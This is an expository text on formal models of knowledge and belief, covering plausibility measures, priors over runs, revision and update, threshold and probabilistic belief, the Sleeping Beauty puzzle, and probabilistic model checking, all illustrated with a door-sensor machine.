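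In a finite system, the definition of belief amounts to truth in the most plausible worlds. There is always a smallest set of worlds that is more plausible than its complement, and an agent with a single measure believes what is true throughout that set. An infinite system may have no such set. Suppose that an agent knows only that *n* is a natural number and finds larger numbers more plausible than smaller ones. Let a finite set be as plausible as its largest member, and let all infinite sets have the highest plausibility. The agent believes that *n* is at least 1, at least 2, and so on, because only finitely many numbers violate each of these statements. But no number satisfies all of them, so there is no set of most plausible worlds, and no accessibility relation could produce these beliefs. This difference doesn't show up in the axioms, because any formula about belief that is true somewhere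 in an infinite structure is also true somewhere in a finite one.

### Agents that do not know what is plausible

The definition of belief uses K because an agent may have different plausibility measures at points it cannot distinguish. Friedman and Halpern give the example of an island with two tribes, the Rightfeet, who usually tell the truth, and the Leftfeet, who usually lie. Alice, a visitor, meets a native called Bob and doesn't know his tribe. What he tells her is probably true in the worlds where he is a Rightfoot and probably false in the worlds where he is a Leftfoot, so she is unsure which of two plausibility measures is right.

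The condition SDP, for state-determined plausibilities, requires an agent to have the same plausibility measure at all points it cannot distinguish, so the measure is a function of the agent's local state. The K in the definition of belief is then redundant, because if φ is more plausible than ¬φ at one point, it is also more plausible at every point the agent cannot distinguish from that one. With one agent, CONS and SDP together also lower the complexity of deciding whether a formula is valid to that of deciding whether a propositional formula is a tautology.

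SDP is a natural condition for the door machine if the plausibility measure is meant to represent the machine's own view. But being able to drop SDP weakens a common objection to rankings, that they force an agent to compare everything. An agent that cannot tell whether *a* or *b* is more plausible could consider two rankings possible, one for each answer.

### Diagnosing a circuit

Friedman and Halpern apply the theory to fault diagnosis, a standard problem in artificial intelligence. Their circuit is a full adder, which adds three bits and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. It has five gates:

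- X₁ outputs 1 if exactly one of the first two inputs is 1.
- X₂ does the same with X₁'s output and the third input, and gives the sum bit.
- A₁ outputs 1 if the first two inputs are both 1.
- A₂ outputs 1 if X₁'s output and the third input are both 1.
- O₁ outputs 1 if A₁ or A₂ does, and gives the carry bit.

An agent sets the inputs and sees the two outputs, but not the lines inside. A working gate follows its rule, while a faulty one may output anything.

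If all three inputs are 1 and both outputs are 1, the circuit has given the right answer, but the agent still doesn't know that the circuit is free of faults. A₂ might be broken, for example, since A₁ is enough to produce the carry.

Now suppose that the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, and that the sum bit is 1 and the carry bit 0. The correct outputs are the reverse, so the agent knows that something is broken. There are three minimal explanations, meaning sets of faulty gates that account for the outputs and have no smaller subset that does:

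- {X₁}: X₁ wrongly outputs 0, and the other gates pass on the error.
- {X₂, O₁}: both output gates are wrong.
- {X₂, A₂}: X₂ gets the sum wrong, and A₂ wrongly tells O₁ that there is nothing to carry.

The agent's beliefs depend on the plausibility ordering. If fewer faults are always more plausible, {X₁} is the most plausible of the three explanations, and the agent believes that X₁ is faulty. If instead one set of faults is more plausible than another only when it is a proper subset of the other, the three explanations are incomparable, because none contains another. The agent then believes only that one of the three is correct. It therefore believes that X₁ or X₂ is faulty, but has no belief about which.

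Both orderings can be justified by small probabilities. If the gates fail independently, each with probability ε, a particular set of *k* faults among *n* gates has probability ε^*k*(1 − ε)^(*n* − *k*). As ε shrinks towards 0, the probability of any set of two faults becomes negligible compared with that of any set of one, which gives the ordering by number. If each gate has its own failure probability, and these shrink at unrelated rates, two very unreliable gates could fail together more often than one very reliable gate fails, so only comparisons between a set and its subsets still hold.

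The two agents have the same circuit and the same observation, but they disagree about X₁ because they make different assumptions about the reliability of gates. Friedman and Halpern point out that the diagnosis literature already used both orderings, with the ordering by inclusion appearing in Reiter's theory.

### A prior on whole runs

So far, nothing connects an agent's plausibility measure at one moment with its measure at the next. Friedman and Halpern also admit a more basic gap. They write that it is easy to see where the indistinguishability relations come from, but "the same cannot be said for the plausibility spaces".

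Their solution follows the Bayesian treatment of probability. The agent starts with a prior, which is a plausibility measure on whole runs, and conditions it on what it learns. Conditioning a probability measure on an event *E* means setting Pr(*A* | *E*) = Pr(*A* ∩ *E*) / Pr(*E*). Plausibilities can't be divided, but belief depends only on comparisons, so it is enough to require

Pl(*A* | *E*) ≤ Pl(*B* | *E*) if and only if Pl(*A* ∩ *E*) ≤ Pl(*B* ∩ *E*).

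In other words, the agent discards the possibilities outside *E* and keeps the rest in their old order.

The agent conditions its prior on its local state. At a point (*r*, *m*), it keeps the runs that pass through some point indistinguishable from (*r*, *m*), and the point at time *m* on each of these runs gets that run's plausibility. The prior must be on runs rather than points because an agent's local state changes when it learns something. It then no longer considers possible any of the points it did before, though it may still consider possible the runs they belong to.

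The construction works best when the system is synchronous and agents have perfect recall. In a synchronous system, agents always know the time, so they can distinguish any two points at different times. An agent with perfect recall never forgets, so if it cannot distinguish two runs at time *m* + 1, it could not distinguish them at time *m* either. Under both assumptions, the set of runs the agent considers possible never grows, and the agent can compute its new measure from its previous one and what it has just learned. If the agent can forget, runs it had excluded may become possible again. If it can lose track of time, it may consider several points on one run possible, and it isn't clear how to divide the run's plausibility among them.

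The agent whose prior orders faults by number believes that only X₁ is faulty. Suppose that faults are permanent and the agent runs a second test, with all inputs at 0. The sum bit is 0, as it should be, but the carry bit is 1. A fault in X₁ cannot explain this, because A₁ and A₂ each have an input fixed at 0. At least one of A₁, A₂ and O₁ must be faulty, so the agent has to give up its belief. It moves to the five two-fault explanations that fit both tests: {X₁, A₁}, {X₁, A₂}, {X₁, O₁}, {X₂, A₂} and {X₂, O₁}. The agent that orders faults by inclusion arrives at the same five. It keeps the two explanations that still fit and extends {X₁} with A₁, A₂ or O₁.

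If belief meant having probability 1, the first agent could not condition on the second test result, because that result would have had probability 0 and the calculation would require dividing by zero. Bayesians usually avoid this by giving every event of interest some positive probability, however small. But then an agent that believes only what has probability 1 has no beliefs that could turn out false. Plausibilities avoid the difficulty because the remaining runs are still ordered after the most plausible ones are ruled out.

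Requiring a prior excludes few orderly ways of changing one's mind, because almost all of them amount to conditioning on some prior. A system is coherent if whatever an agent finds completely implausible stays that way. Friedman and Halpern prove that any coherent, synchronous system with perfect recall and CONS can be embedded in a larger system whose plausibilities come from a prior. The embedding preserves every formula that compares an agent's beliefs at successive moments of a run.

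Friedman and Halpern conclude that they have reduced their original problem to "the simpler question of where the prior comes from". They concede that this question is "far from trivial", but say that anyone who uses Bayesian methods faces it too, and that many applications have a natural prior.

The door machine shows why the answer matters. Suppose the door is nearly always open, so a closed door is also surprising and has rank 1. Suppose too that the ranks of independent surprises are added together.

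| Run | Door | Sensor | Reading | Rank if only faults are surprising | Rank if closed doors are too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | closed | works | "closed" | 0 | 1 |
| *r*₂ | closed | faulty | "open" | 1 | 2 |
| *r*₃ | open | works | "open" | 0 | 0 |
| *r*₄ | open | faulty | "closed" | 1 | 1 |

With the second ranking, a machine that reads "closed" has no belief about the door, because *r*₁ and *r*₄ are equally surprising. It still prints "the door is closed", so its statement is not sincere even in *r*₁, where it is true. If a closed door had rank 2, the machine would believe that the door was open and the sensor faulty. In general, the machine believes the reading "closed" only if a faulty sensor would be more surprising than a closed door.

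### Revision and update

Research on belief change has focused on two sets of rules. Belief revision, due to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, concerns an agent that adopts a new belief that may contradict its old ones. Belief update, due to Katsuno and Mendelzon, concerns an agent that learns that the world has changed. Friedman and Halpern show in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II* that both amount to conditioning, with different priors.

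Suppose that a machine believes a door is closed and then learns that it is open. Under the prior for revision, the machine fully believes that the basic facts never change, so it concludes that the door was open all along and its earlier belief was wrong. Under the prior for update, facts may change, and the most plausible runs are those in which abnormal events happen as late as possible. The machine therefore concludes that someone has just opened the door.

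The contrast between revision and update depends partly on the language used to describe the world. The statement "the door is closed" can change its truth value, but adding a time, as in "the door is closed at time 0", fixes it. When Friedman and Halpern replace every undated statement with a family of dated ones, a system built for update comes close to meeting the requirements for revision. It fails only because its prior need not order all the runs, and some variants of revision don't require such an ordering.

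Both sets of rules also assume that an observation carries no information beyond its content. Friedman and Halpern give the counterexample of a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston and perhaps also learns from this that Nepal has cable television.

### Can an agent believe that it knows?

When the door machine reads "closed", it believes that the door is closed but knows that it does not know this. Since it believes whatever it knows, it also believes that it does not know. Roughly, it believes that the door is closed but accepts that it could be wrong.

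Some philosophers have a stronger attitude in mind, one that feels from the inside just like knowledge. An agent that believes φ in this sense also believes that it knows φ:

Bφ ⇒ BKφ

We cannot simply add this axiom to the system. In *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996), Halpern traces the difficulty to work by Lenzen in 1978. Assume that knowledge obeys S5, belief obeys KD45, and agents believe what they know. Suppose an agent believes φ but does not know it.

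1. By the new axiom, the agent believes that it knows φ.
2. By negative introspection, it knows that it does not know φ.
3. It believes what it knows, so it believes that it does not know φ.
4. It now believes both Kφ and ¬Kφ, which KD45 forbids.

Every belief is then knowledge, and knowledge is always true, so false beliefs are impossible and no such agent can exist. We therefore have to drop one of the assumptions.

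Stalnaker gives up negative introspection for knowledge. In his system, as *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* presents it, knowledge obeys S4, which is S5 without that axiom, and agents believe that they know whatever they believe. Belief then turns out to be definable:

Bφ ⇔ ¬K¬Kφ

In Stalnaker's system, an agent believes φ exactly when, for all it knows, it knows φ. If it believes φ, it believes that it knows φ. Since its beliefs are consistent, it doesn't also believe that it fails to know φ, so it doesn't know that it fails to know φ. Conversely, if the agent doesn't believe φ, it knows that it doesn't. It also knows that it would believe φ if it knew φ, so it knows that it doesn't know φ. The resulting logic of belief is KD45, and knowledge obeys S4.2, a logic between S4 and S5.

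This system seems to handle the door machine well. Let *r*₄ have access to itself and to *r*₁, but let *r*₁ have access only to itself. In *r*₁, where the sensor works, the machine knows that the door is closed. In *r*₄ it doesn't know this, but it believes it, because it cannot exclude being in *r*₁. This is close to how we ordinarily talk about people with good and bad eyesight. But the machine has the same local state in both runs, so the access relation is no longer indistinguishability. If K is truth at all indistinguishable points, negative introspection must hold, and ¬K¬Kφ is equivalent to Kφ.

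Voorbraak's *The logic of objective knowledge and rational belief* (1990) keeps S5 for knowledge, combines it with KD45 belief, and questions whether agents believe everything they know. According to Halpern, an agent in this system can know an ordinary fact without believing it. That sounds odd for people but less so for machines, because an outside observer ascribes the knowledge, and the machine's state may carry information that its beliefs don't reflect. Voorbraak's *Generalized Kripke models for epistemic logic* (1991) uses the same two notions to define justified true belief and shows that justified true belief then has the logic S4.2, as knowledge does for Stalnaker.

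Halpern's own, narrower repair restricts Kφ ⇒ Bφ to formulas φ that contain no K or B. The usual arguments for the principle concern ordinary facts, such as whether it is raining, but step 3 of the proof applies it to a statement about the agent's own knowledge. To interpret K and B, let *W* be the worlds compatible with the agent's information and *W*′ the smaller set it takes seriously. Knowledge is truth throughout *W* and belief is truth throughout *W*′, but a K inside the scope of a B also means truth throughout *W*′. For a door machine that reads "closed", *W* contains *r*₁ and *r*₄, and *W*′ contains only *r*₁. The machine therefore believes that it knows that the door is closed, even though it knows that it does not know this. Halpern proves that the resulting logic is sound and complete and allows false beliefs. The drawback is that "know" means one thing when the machine knows something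 and another when it believes that it knows.

The remaining option is to reject Bφ ⇒ BKφ, as Kraus and Lehmann, Moses and Shoham, and Friedman and Halpern do. Halpern is most sympathetic to this option because it makes situations relatively easy to model. It also seems right for the door machine, whose printed statement gives no reason to think it considers its sensor infallible. But a machine that allows for error may need to know how likely the error is. A fault with rank 1 is more surprising than no fault, but the ranking does not distinguish a sensor that fails once in ten readings from one that fails once in a million.

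## Belief as high probability given the local state

Unlike a ranking, a probability can express how often a sensor fails. An agent's degree of belief in a fact is the probability of that fact given the agent's local state. We can say the agent believes the fact if this probability is high enough.

Halpern and Tuttle developed the idea for systems of interacting agents in *Knowledge, Probability, and Adversaries* (Journal of the ACM, 1993). A year later, in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability*, Fagin and Halpern published a general model in which each agent has a probability space in each possible world. Friedman and Halpern's plausibility structures are the same model with plausibilities in place of probabilities.

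### From runs to degrees of belief

The agent starts with a prior, here a probability measure μ on whole runs, and conditions it on its local state. This is simple in a synchronous system, where a run passes through a given local state at most once. Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, define the degree of belief β(φ) of an agent in local state ℓ as

β(φ) = μ(φ is true when the agent is in ℓ | the agent is in ℓ at some time).

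The agent's degree of belief in φ at local state ℓ, β(φ), is the total probability of the runs that pass through ℓ with φ true at that point, divided by the total probability of all runs that pass through ℓ. This requires ℓ to have positive probability. Because β(φ) depends only on ℓ, it is the same at all points the agent cannot distinguish, so the agent knows its own degree of belief.

In the door example, we can treat each run as one point. Suppose the sensor is faulty in 2 per cent of cases, whether the door is open or closed, and the machine is used in two buildings. Half of the doors are closed in the first building, and 1 in 100 is closed in the second.

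| Run | Door | Sensor | Reading | Probability if half of doors are closed | Probability if 1 in 100 is closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r*₁ | closed | works | "closed" | 0.49 | 0.0098 |
| *r*₂ | closed | faulty | "open" | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| *r*₃ | open | works | "open" | 0.49 | 0.9702 |
| *r*₄ | open | faulty | "closed" | 0.01 | 0.0198 |

A machine that reads "closed" is in *r*₁ or *r*₄. In the first building, its degree of belief that the door is closed is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01) = 0.98. In the second, it is 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0198), or about 0.33.

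In both buildings, the machine prints "the door is closed" and its sensor is right 98 per cent of the time. But in the second building it does not believe what it prints, because closed doors are so rare there that most "closed" readings come from sensor faults. After a "closed" reading, the machine's degree of belief that the door is closed is above 1/2 exactly when closed doors are more common than sensor faults, which is the same comparison used in the ranking of surprises.

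### Choices that have no probability

The calculation uses the proportion of closed doors, which often nobody knows. *Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* points out that the distribution of a user's inputs to a system is also often unknown. The same problem arises with a scheduler's choices, such as which processors fail and how. In security, the attacker's whole strategy may be unknown. *An Epistemic Foundation for Authentication Logics (Extended Abstract)* (2017) avoids putting a single probability measure on all runs, because that would require a probability for each protocol the attacker might be using.

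The standard solution is to fix all such choices before introducing any probabilities. Halpern and Tuttle call a complete set of these choices an adversary. Each adversary leaves a group of runs that differ only in chance events. Each group has its own probability measure, but the adversaries themselves have no probabilities.

An agent's degree of belief then depends on both its local state and the adversary. Since the agent may not know which adversary it faces, its degree of belief can differ between two points it cannot distinguish. This cannot happen under Fagin and Halpern's condition that an agent has the same probability space in all the worlds it considers possible. According to *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019), the condition suits situations where no nonprobabilistic choice leads to different distributions in those worlds. Otherwise, we can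 say at most that the agent knows the probability of φ is at least some number, provided this holds for every adversary it cannot rule out.

Suppose an adversary decides whether the door is open or closed. The runs then form two groups, one for each choice, with *r*₁ and *r*₂ in the first and *r*₃ and *r*₄ in the second. In each group, the sensor works with probability 0.98. Once the reading is "closed", only *r*₁ remains in the first group and only *r*₄ in the second. The machine's degree of belief that the door is closed is 1 in *r*₁ and 0 in *r*₄, and the machine cannot tell which run it is in. The sensor is guaranteed to be correct with probability 0.98, whatever the adversary does, only before it gives a reading.

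We can also restrict the adversary to choosing the proportion of closed doors. If this can be anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, a machine that reads "closed" knows that its degree of belief is between about 0.33 and 0.98.

Some researchers do not attribute the probabilities to the agents. In *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), the processes have knowledge, but the adversary or the environment assigns the probabilities.

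### Betting against different opponents

Fixing the adversary does not settle which information to condition on. Suppose a fair coin has landed, and Carl has seen it but Ann has not. We could say that the probability of heads is 1/2 for Ann, or that it is already 0 or 1 and she doesn't know which. Halpern and Tuttle show that both answers are right, but for bets against different opponents.

If Ann bets on heads at even odds against someone who has not seen the coin either, she breaks even on average. If Carl offers her the same bet, she should refuse, because he can choose to offer it only when the coin has landed tails. Halpern and Tuttle's construction conditions on the points compatible with both the agent's information and the opponent's. The resulting probabilities determine which bets are safe against that opponent, meaning that the agent does not lose money on average, whatever strategy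 the opponent uses to decide when to offer them.

The degree of belief β is the probability relative to an opponent who has the same information as the agent. If the opponent instead knows the complete global state, every fact about the present has probability 0 or 1, and only future chance events have probabilities in between.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the door is closed. In the first building, a machine that reads "closed" can safely pay up to 98 cents for it if the seller knows only the reading. If the seller is standing next to the door, no price above zero is safe, because the seller may offer tickets only when the door is open. An opponent with exactly the machine's information is the natural choice for describing the machine's own view, and Zamir and Moses make the same choice.

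### Agents that do not know the time

If an agent does not know the time, the definition of β no longer applies, and we again have the problem of dividing one run among several points. In *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, van der Meyden and Patra (2015) consider only synchronous systems because probabilistic knowledge is harder to define in others, but many real systems have no shared clock.

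Halpern (2018) examines the difficulty in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* using a puzzle popularized by the philosopher Adam Elga. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. The problem is to determine how strongly she should believe, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

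There are two runs, one for heads and one for tails, each with probability 1/2. Sleeping Beauty's local state on waking occurs at one point of the heads run and at two points of the tails run. Halpern compares two ways of dividing the probability among these three points.

- Halpern and Tuttle's rule keeps the probability of each run the same, however many of the points lie on it. Heads has probability 1/2, and the two points on the tails run share the other 1/2.
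- Elga's rule gives every point the probability of its run and then rescales so that the total is 1. The three points are equally probable, so heads has probability 1/3.

The rules agree if every positive-probability run that passes through the local state does so the same number of times. In a synchronous system that number is always one, so the rules always agree.

Halpern and Tuttle's rule and Elga's rule can give different degrees of belief for a door machine without a clock. Suppose a working sensor sends its reading once, a faulty one sends it twice, and the machine resets after each reading. In the first building, Halpern and Tuttle's rule gives a degree of belief of 0.98 after the reading "closed". Elga's rule counts *r*₄ twice and gives 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.02), or about 0.96. If a faulty sensor sent its reading 49 times, Elga's rule would give 1/2.

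Counting how often the coin lands heads doesn't settle the matter, because it does so in half of all experiments but at a third of all wakings. Betting doesn't settle it either. Suppose Sleeping Beauty wins $1 each time she wakes and guesses the coin correctly. She expects to win $1 if she always says "tails" and 50 cents if she always says "heads", so she should say "tails" even if she considers the two equally likely. If she can win only $1 per experiment, neither guess is better.

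Elga also argues that if she learned it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, and that this leads to the answer 1/3. Halpern accepts the first point but not the second. In the original story, she never learns what day it is, and the probability of heads given that it is Monday may differ from the probability of heads after she learns it is Monday.

Halpern attributes the Sleeping Beauty puzzle more to Beauty's ignorance of the time than to her forgetting. The same two runs could describe an agent who forgets nothing but does not notice time passing, and that agent would face the same question.

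### Thresholds and lotteries

We can define belief in terms of degrees of belief by choosing a threshold *t* between 1/2 and 1 and saying that the agent believes φ if β(φ) ≥ *t*. With a threshold of 0.95, a machine in the first building that reads "closed" believes that the door is closed, rightly in *r*₁ and wrongly in *r*₄. The deceptive machine, which prints "the door is closed" when the reading is "open", has a degree of belief of only 0.02 in what it prints, so the definition distinguishes its lie from the honest error in *r*₄.

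Belief defined this way also has several properties that KD45 requires. An agent cannot believe both φ and ¬φ, because their probabilities add up to 1. If it believes φ, it believes everything that follows from φ alone, since a consequence of φ is at least as probable as φ. Both introspection axioms hold because the agent knows its own degrees of belief.

But an agent may believe two statements without believing their conjunction, as with the device that has one faulty component out of three. A threshold above 2/3 would avoid the problem for that device, but not for a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing, so an agent with a threshold of 0.95 believes of each ticket that it will lose. It also believes that one ticket will win, so its beliefs cannot all be true. It does not believe that every ticket will lose, because that has probability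 0. A higher threshold doesn't help, because the same thing happens with a larger lottery.

The distribution axiom fails, so the logic of threshold belief is weaker than KD45. This may be an advantage for machines. Suppose a control room receives "closed" readings from three independent door machines in the first building. Each reading is correct with probability 0.98, but all three are correct with probability 0.98³, or about 0.94, which is below the threshold. With a hundred machines, the probability falls to about 0.13. It seems reasonable for the control room to believe each reading and still doubt that all hundred are correct.

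The other drawback is that someone has to choose the threshold. Zamir and Moses mention that a criminal court convicts only if guilt is beyond reasonable doubt, while civil cases in the UK require only a balance of probabilities. A machine's local state does not determine which threshold to apply.

Requiring probability 1, or certainty, would avoid both the lottery and the choice of threshold. Halpern (2013), in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty*, proves that the axioms of KD45 are sound and complete for certainty when an agent has one fixed probability measure. Certainty can be false, but only in a set of worlds with total probability 0, because if φ is false in a world with positive probability, φ has a probability below 1. If every world has positive probability, certainty obeys S5, just as knowledge does. The door machine could be certain in *r*₄ that the door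 was closed only if *r*₄ had probability 0, so this definition cannot represent an error that happens in 1 case in 100.

A compromise is to consider a sequence of probability measures and say that the agent believes φ if its degree of belief in φ tends to 1. Suppose half of the doors are closed and the fault rate ε shrinks towards 0. When the machine reads "closed", its degree of belief that the door is closed is 1 − ε, which tends to 1. The machine therefore believes this even in *r*₄, which has a positive probability at every stage. The agent also believes the conjunction of any two statements it believes, because if their probabilities both tend to 1, so does the probability that both are true. In the lottery with 100 tickets, the probability that a given ticket will lose stays at 0.99, so the agent has no belief about whether that ticket will lose.

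As with the circuit's gates, the result depends on which probabilities shrink and how fast. If the proportion of closed doors is also ε, a machine that reads "closed" has a degree of belief of 1/2 however small ε becomes. This matches the tie between *r*₁ and *r*₄ when faults and closed doors were equally surprising. The limit also discards the actual fault rate, which was the reason for introducing probabilities.

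### What an agent must believe when it acts

Zamir and Moses ask how degrees of belief relate to successful action. If success requires that a condition always hold when an agent performs an action, the agent must know that the condition holds whenever it acts. Moses calls this the Knowledge of Preconditions principle. But many systems guarantee success only with high probability, and then the agent may sometimes act without any confidence that it will succeed.

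In their example, Alice and Bob want to fire at the same time, but each message between them is lost independently with probability 0.1. Alice starts with a signal that tells her whether to fire. If it is on, she sends Bob two messages and later fires whatever happens. If Bob receives at least one of them, he replies "Yes" and fires at the same time as Alice. Otherwise he replies "No" and does not fire. Both of Alice's messages are lost with probability 0.01, so when she fires, Bob fires too with probability 0.99.

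| What Alice has received when she fires | Probability, given that she fires | Her degree of belief that Bob is firing |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| "No" | 0.009 | 0 |

If Alice receives "No", she fires even though she is certain that Bob will not. But her average degree of belief when she fires is 0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99, which equals the probability that Bob fires with her.

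Zamir and Moses prove more generally that an agent's expected degree of belief in a condition φ when it performs an action equals the probability that φ holds when it performs that action. They assume a synchronous system, a finite number of runs and a fixed adversary. They also assume that the agent performs the action at most once in a run, which we can ensure by treating "the third time the agent fires" as a separate action. Finally, they assume that within each local state, whether φ holds is independent of whether the agent acts.

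Independence can fail if the agent acts at random. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and let φ be "the agent is performing the first action". When the agent performs that action, φ is certainly true, but given the agent's local state before the toss, φ has a probability of only 1/2. Independence always holds if the local state determines whether the agent performs the action, or if φ concerns only what has happened up to that moment.

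The proof has three steps.

1. Divide the runs in which the agent acts into groups, according to its local state when it acts. Each run belongs to exactly one group, because the agent acts only once.
2. The probability that φ holds when the agent acts is the average of its probabilities within the groups, weighted by the probability of each group.
3. By independence, the probability of φ within a group equals the probability of φ given the local state alone, which is the agent's degree of belief there. The weighted average is therefore the expected degree of belief.

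It follows that if φ holds with probability at least 1 − *x*² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − *x* the agent's degree of belief in φ is at least 1 − *x*. Call 1 − β(φ) the agent's doubt. By the theorem, its expected doubt is at most *x*². If its doubt exceeded *x* with probability greater than *x*, its expected doubt would exceed *x*². So its doubt is at most *x* with probability at least 1 − *x*.

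With *x* = 0.1, an agent whose actions succeed at least 99 per cent of the time must have a degree of belief of at least 0.9 for at least 90 per cent of the time. Alice does much better, since her degree of belief is at least 0.99 with probability 0.991.

Zamir and Moses show that an agent can succeed with probability *p* even if its degree of belief is usually below *p*. Suppose that a condition holds with probability 0.95 and that an agent always acts. With probability 0.01, the agent first receives a message that proves the condition true. Otherwise it receives a message that lowers its degree of belief slightly, from 0.95 to 0.94 / 0.99, or about 0.949. Its actions succeed 95 per cent of the time, but its degree of belief when it acts is at least 0.95 in only 1 per cent of runs.

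The theorem also suggests improving a protocol by removing actions taken with a low degree of belief, since these reduce the average. If Alice stops firing when she receives "No", then when she does fire, the probability that Bob also fires rises from 0.99 to about 0.999.

If the door machine's action is printing "the door is closed", the machine acts only when the reading is "closed", so its degree of belief in what it prints is the same every time. By the theorem, this degree of belief equals the proportion of these statements that are true, which is 98 per cent in the first building and about 33 per cent in the second. For a more complicated machine with many local states, a record of how often its statements are true would give its average degree of belief in them, even if nobody could inspect the states. If at least 99 per cent of its statements of some kind are true, it cannot disbelieve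 many of them.

This holds however the machine works, because β describes how informative its local states are and does not require the machine to calculate or represent a probability. The theorem therefore connects reliability with belief in this sense, but it does not show that the machine has any further attitude towards what it prints.

### Which probabilities belong to the machine

Degrees of belief are most plausibly the machine's own when its program is the only source of chance. Zamir and Moses define a probabilistic protocol as a function that assigns to each local state a probability distribution over actions. If a program stores a file on one of ten disks chosen at random, the probability of 1/10 is part of the program. A second process that has not learned which disk was chosen believes to degree 0.1 that the file is on any given disk. Anyone can work this out from the code, without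 consulting a data sheet or judging which events are surprising. Software can also calculate such probabilities from a description of the system.

Even in this case, many programs get their random numbers from a deterministic procedure that generates a long sequence from a starting number, called a seed. The seed determines every choice that depends on the sequence. It is therefore one more input, and its distribution has to come from somewhere else.

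Ordinary inputs are a greater problem. Some programs test whether a number is prime by running random trials. A composite number passes each trial with probability at most 1/4, so it passes ten independent trials with probability less than one in a million, whichever composite number the user enters. But the probability that a number is prime, given that it has passed, depends on which numbers users enter. If they enter only composite numbers, every pass is an error. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* therefore treats a "Yes" from a fallible randomized algorithm as evidence for a fact, which does not require a prior probability for the fact.

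We can separate the evidence from the prior odds in the door example too. The reading "closed" is 49 times as likely when the door is closed as when it is open, because 0.98 / 0.02 = 49. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence and is the same in both buildings. We multiply it by the odds that the door was closed before the reading to get the odds after it. The prior odds are 1 to 1 in the first building and 1 to 99 in the second, so the reading raises them to 49 to 1 and 49 to 99, or degrees of belief of 0.98 and 0.33.

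The machine's local state contains neither the ratio, which depends on the sensor, nor the odds before the reading, which depend on the building. An inspector could measure both by testing a batch of sensors and counting closed doors. Two inspectors with good data should arrive at nearly the same degree of belief, which is a considerable improvement on drawing an accessibility relation by hand.

But the inspectors must first agree on which doors to count. Suppose the manufacturer sends half of its machines to each building. Then 25.5 per cent of doors are closed across all its machines, and the degree of belief after the reading "closed" is about 0.94. For a machine in the first building, the manufacturer could use 0.94 while the building's caretaker uses 0.98. With a threshold of 0.95, the machine believes its own statement according to the caretaker's figure but not the manufacturer's.

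## Checking degrees of belief with model checkers

The door machine has only four runs, so we can work out its degrees of belief by hand. A security protocol may have more than 10⁷⁰ states, and an agent's local state may include everything it has observed so far. Model checkers can sometimes do the calculation for systems of this size, but whoever writes the model still has to supply a probability for every chance event.

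### From a Markov chain to degrees of belief

Runs go on forever, so nobody can give a tool a complete list of them. The usual input is a finite Markov chain, in which a system moves between states with fixed probabilities. Huang, Luo and van der Meyden (2011), in *Symbolic Model Checking of Probabilistic Knowledge*, use a chain with these parts:

- a finite set of states, with a list of the basic facts true in each;
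- the probability PI(*s*) that the system starts in state *s*;
- the probability PT(*s*, *t*) that it moves from *s* to *t* in one step;
- for each agent, a function that gives the agent's observation in each state.

Multiplying the starting probability by the step probabilities gives the probability of any finite history, and these probabilities determine a prior on whole runs. Van der Meyden and Patra derive two systems from the same chain, which differ in how much the agents remember. With perfect recall, an agent's local state is the list of all its observations so far. With what they call the clock semantics, it is the time and the current observation.

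The user also supplies a formula, such as "after one step, the machine's degree of belief that the door is closed is at least 0.95". The tool reports whether the formula is true at the start of every run.

To see how memory matters, suppose the door machine takes a fresh reading at every step, and each reading is wrong with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The door still never changes. The chain has four states, one for each combination of door and current reading. In the first building, where half of the doors are closed, the degrees of belief that the door is closed are as follows.

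| Readings so far | With perfect recall | With clock and current reading only |
|---|---|---|
| "closed" | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| "closed", "closed" | 0.9996 | 0.98 |
| "open", "closed" | 0.5 | 0.98 |

In the second building, where 1 door in 100 is closed, two "closed" readings raise the degree of belief that a door is closed to 0.96 with perfect recall, but it stays at 0.33 without memory.

### The algorithm in MCK

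Huang and colleagues added probability to MCK, an existing model checker for knowledge and time. They knew of no earlier tool that could check formulas combining knowledge, time and an agent's own probabilities. Their five-stage algorithm handles formulas about one agent at a fixed time, *d* steps after the start.

1. For each possible first observation *o*₀ and each state *s*, set P⁰(*o*₀, *s*) to PI(*s*) if the agent observes *o*₀ in *s*, and to 0 otherwise.
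2. Extend the history one observation at a time. If the agent observes *o*ₖ₊₁ in *s*, then Pᵏ⁺¹(*o*₀…*o*ₖ₊₁, *s*) is the sum, over all states *t*, of Pᵏ(*o*₀…*o*ₖ, *t*) × PT(*t*, *s*). Otherwise it is 0.
3. For each history of *d* + 1 observations, find the states in which φ is true. If φ is itself about the agent's knowledge or probabilities, evaluate its innermost part first. Kφ is true if φ is true in every state that the history leaves possible.
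4. Add up Pᵈ over the states where φ is true and divide by the sum of Pᵈ over all states. The result is the agent's degree of belief in φ after that history.
5. Compare the result with the number in the formula, and repeat for every history that can occur.

In the first building, the first "closed" reading gives 0.49 for a closed door and 0.01 for an open one. A second "closed" reading multiplies these by 0.98 and 0.02, which gives 0.4802 and 0.0002. The degree of belief that the door is closed is therefore 0.4802 / 0.4804, or about 0.9996. If the second reading is "open" instead, both products are 0.0098 and the degree of belief is 1/2.

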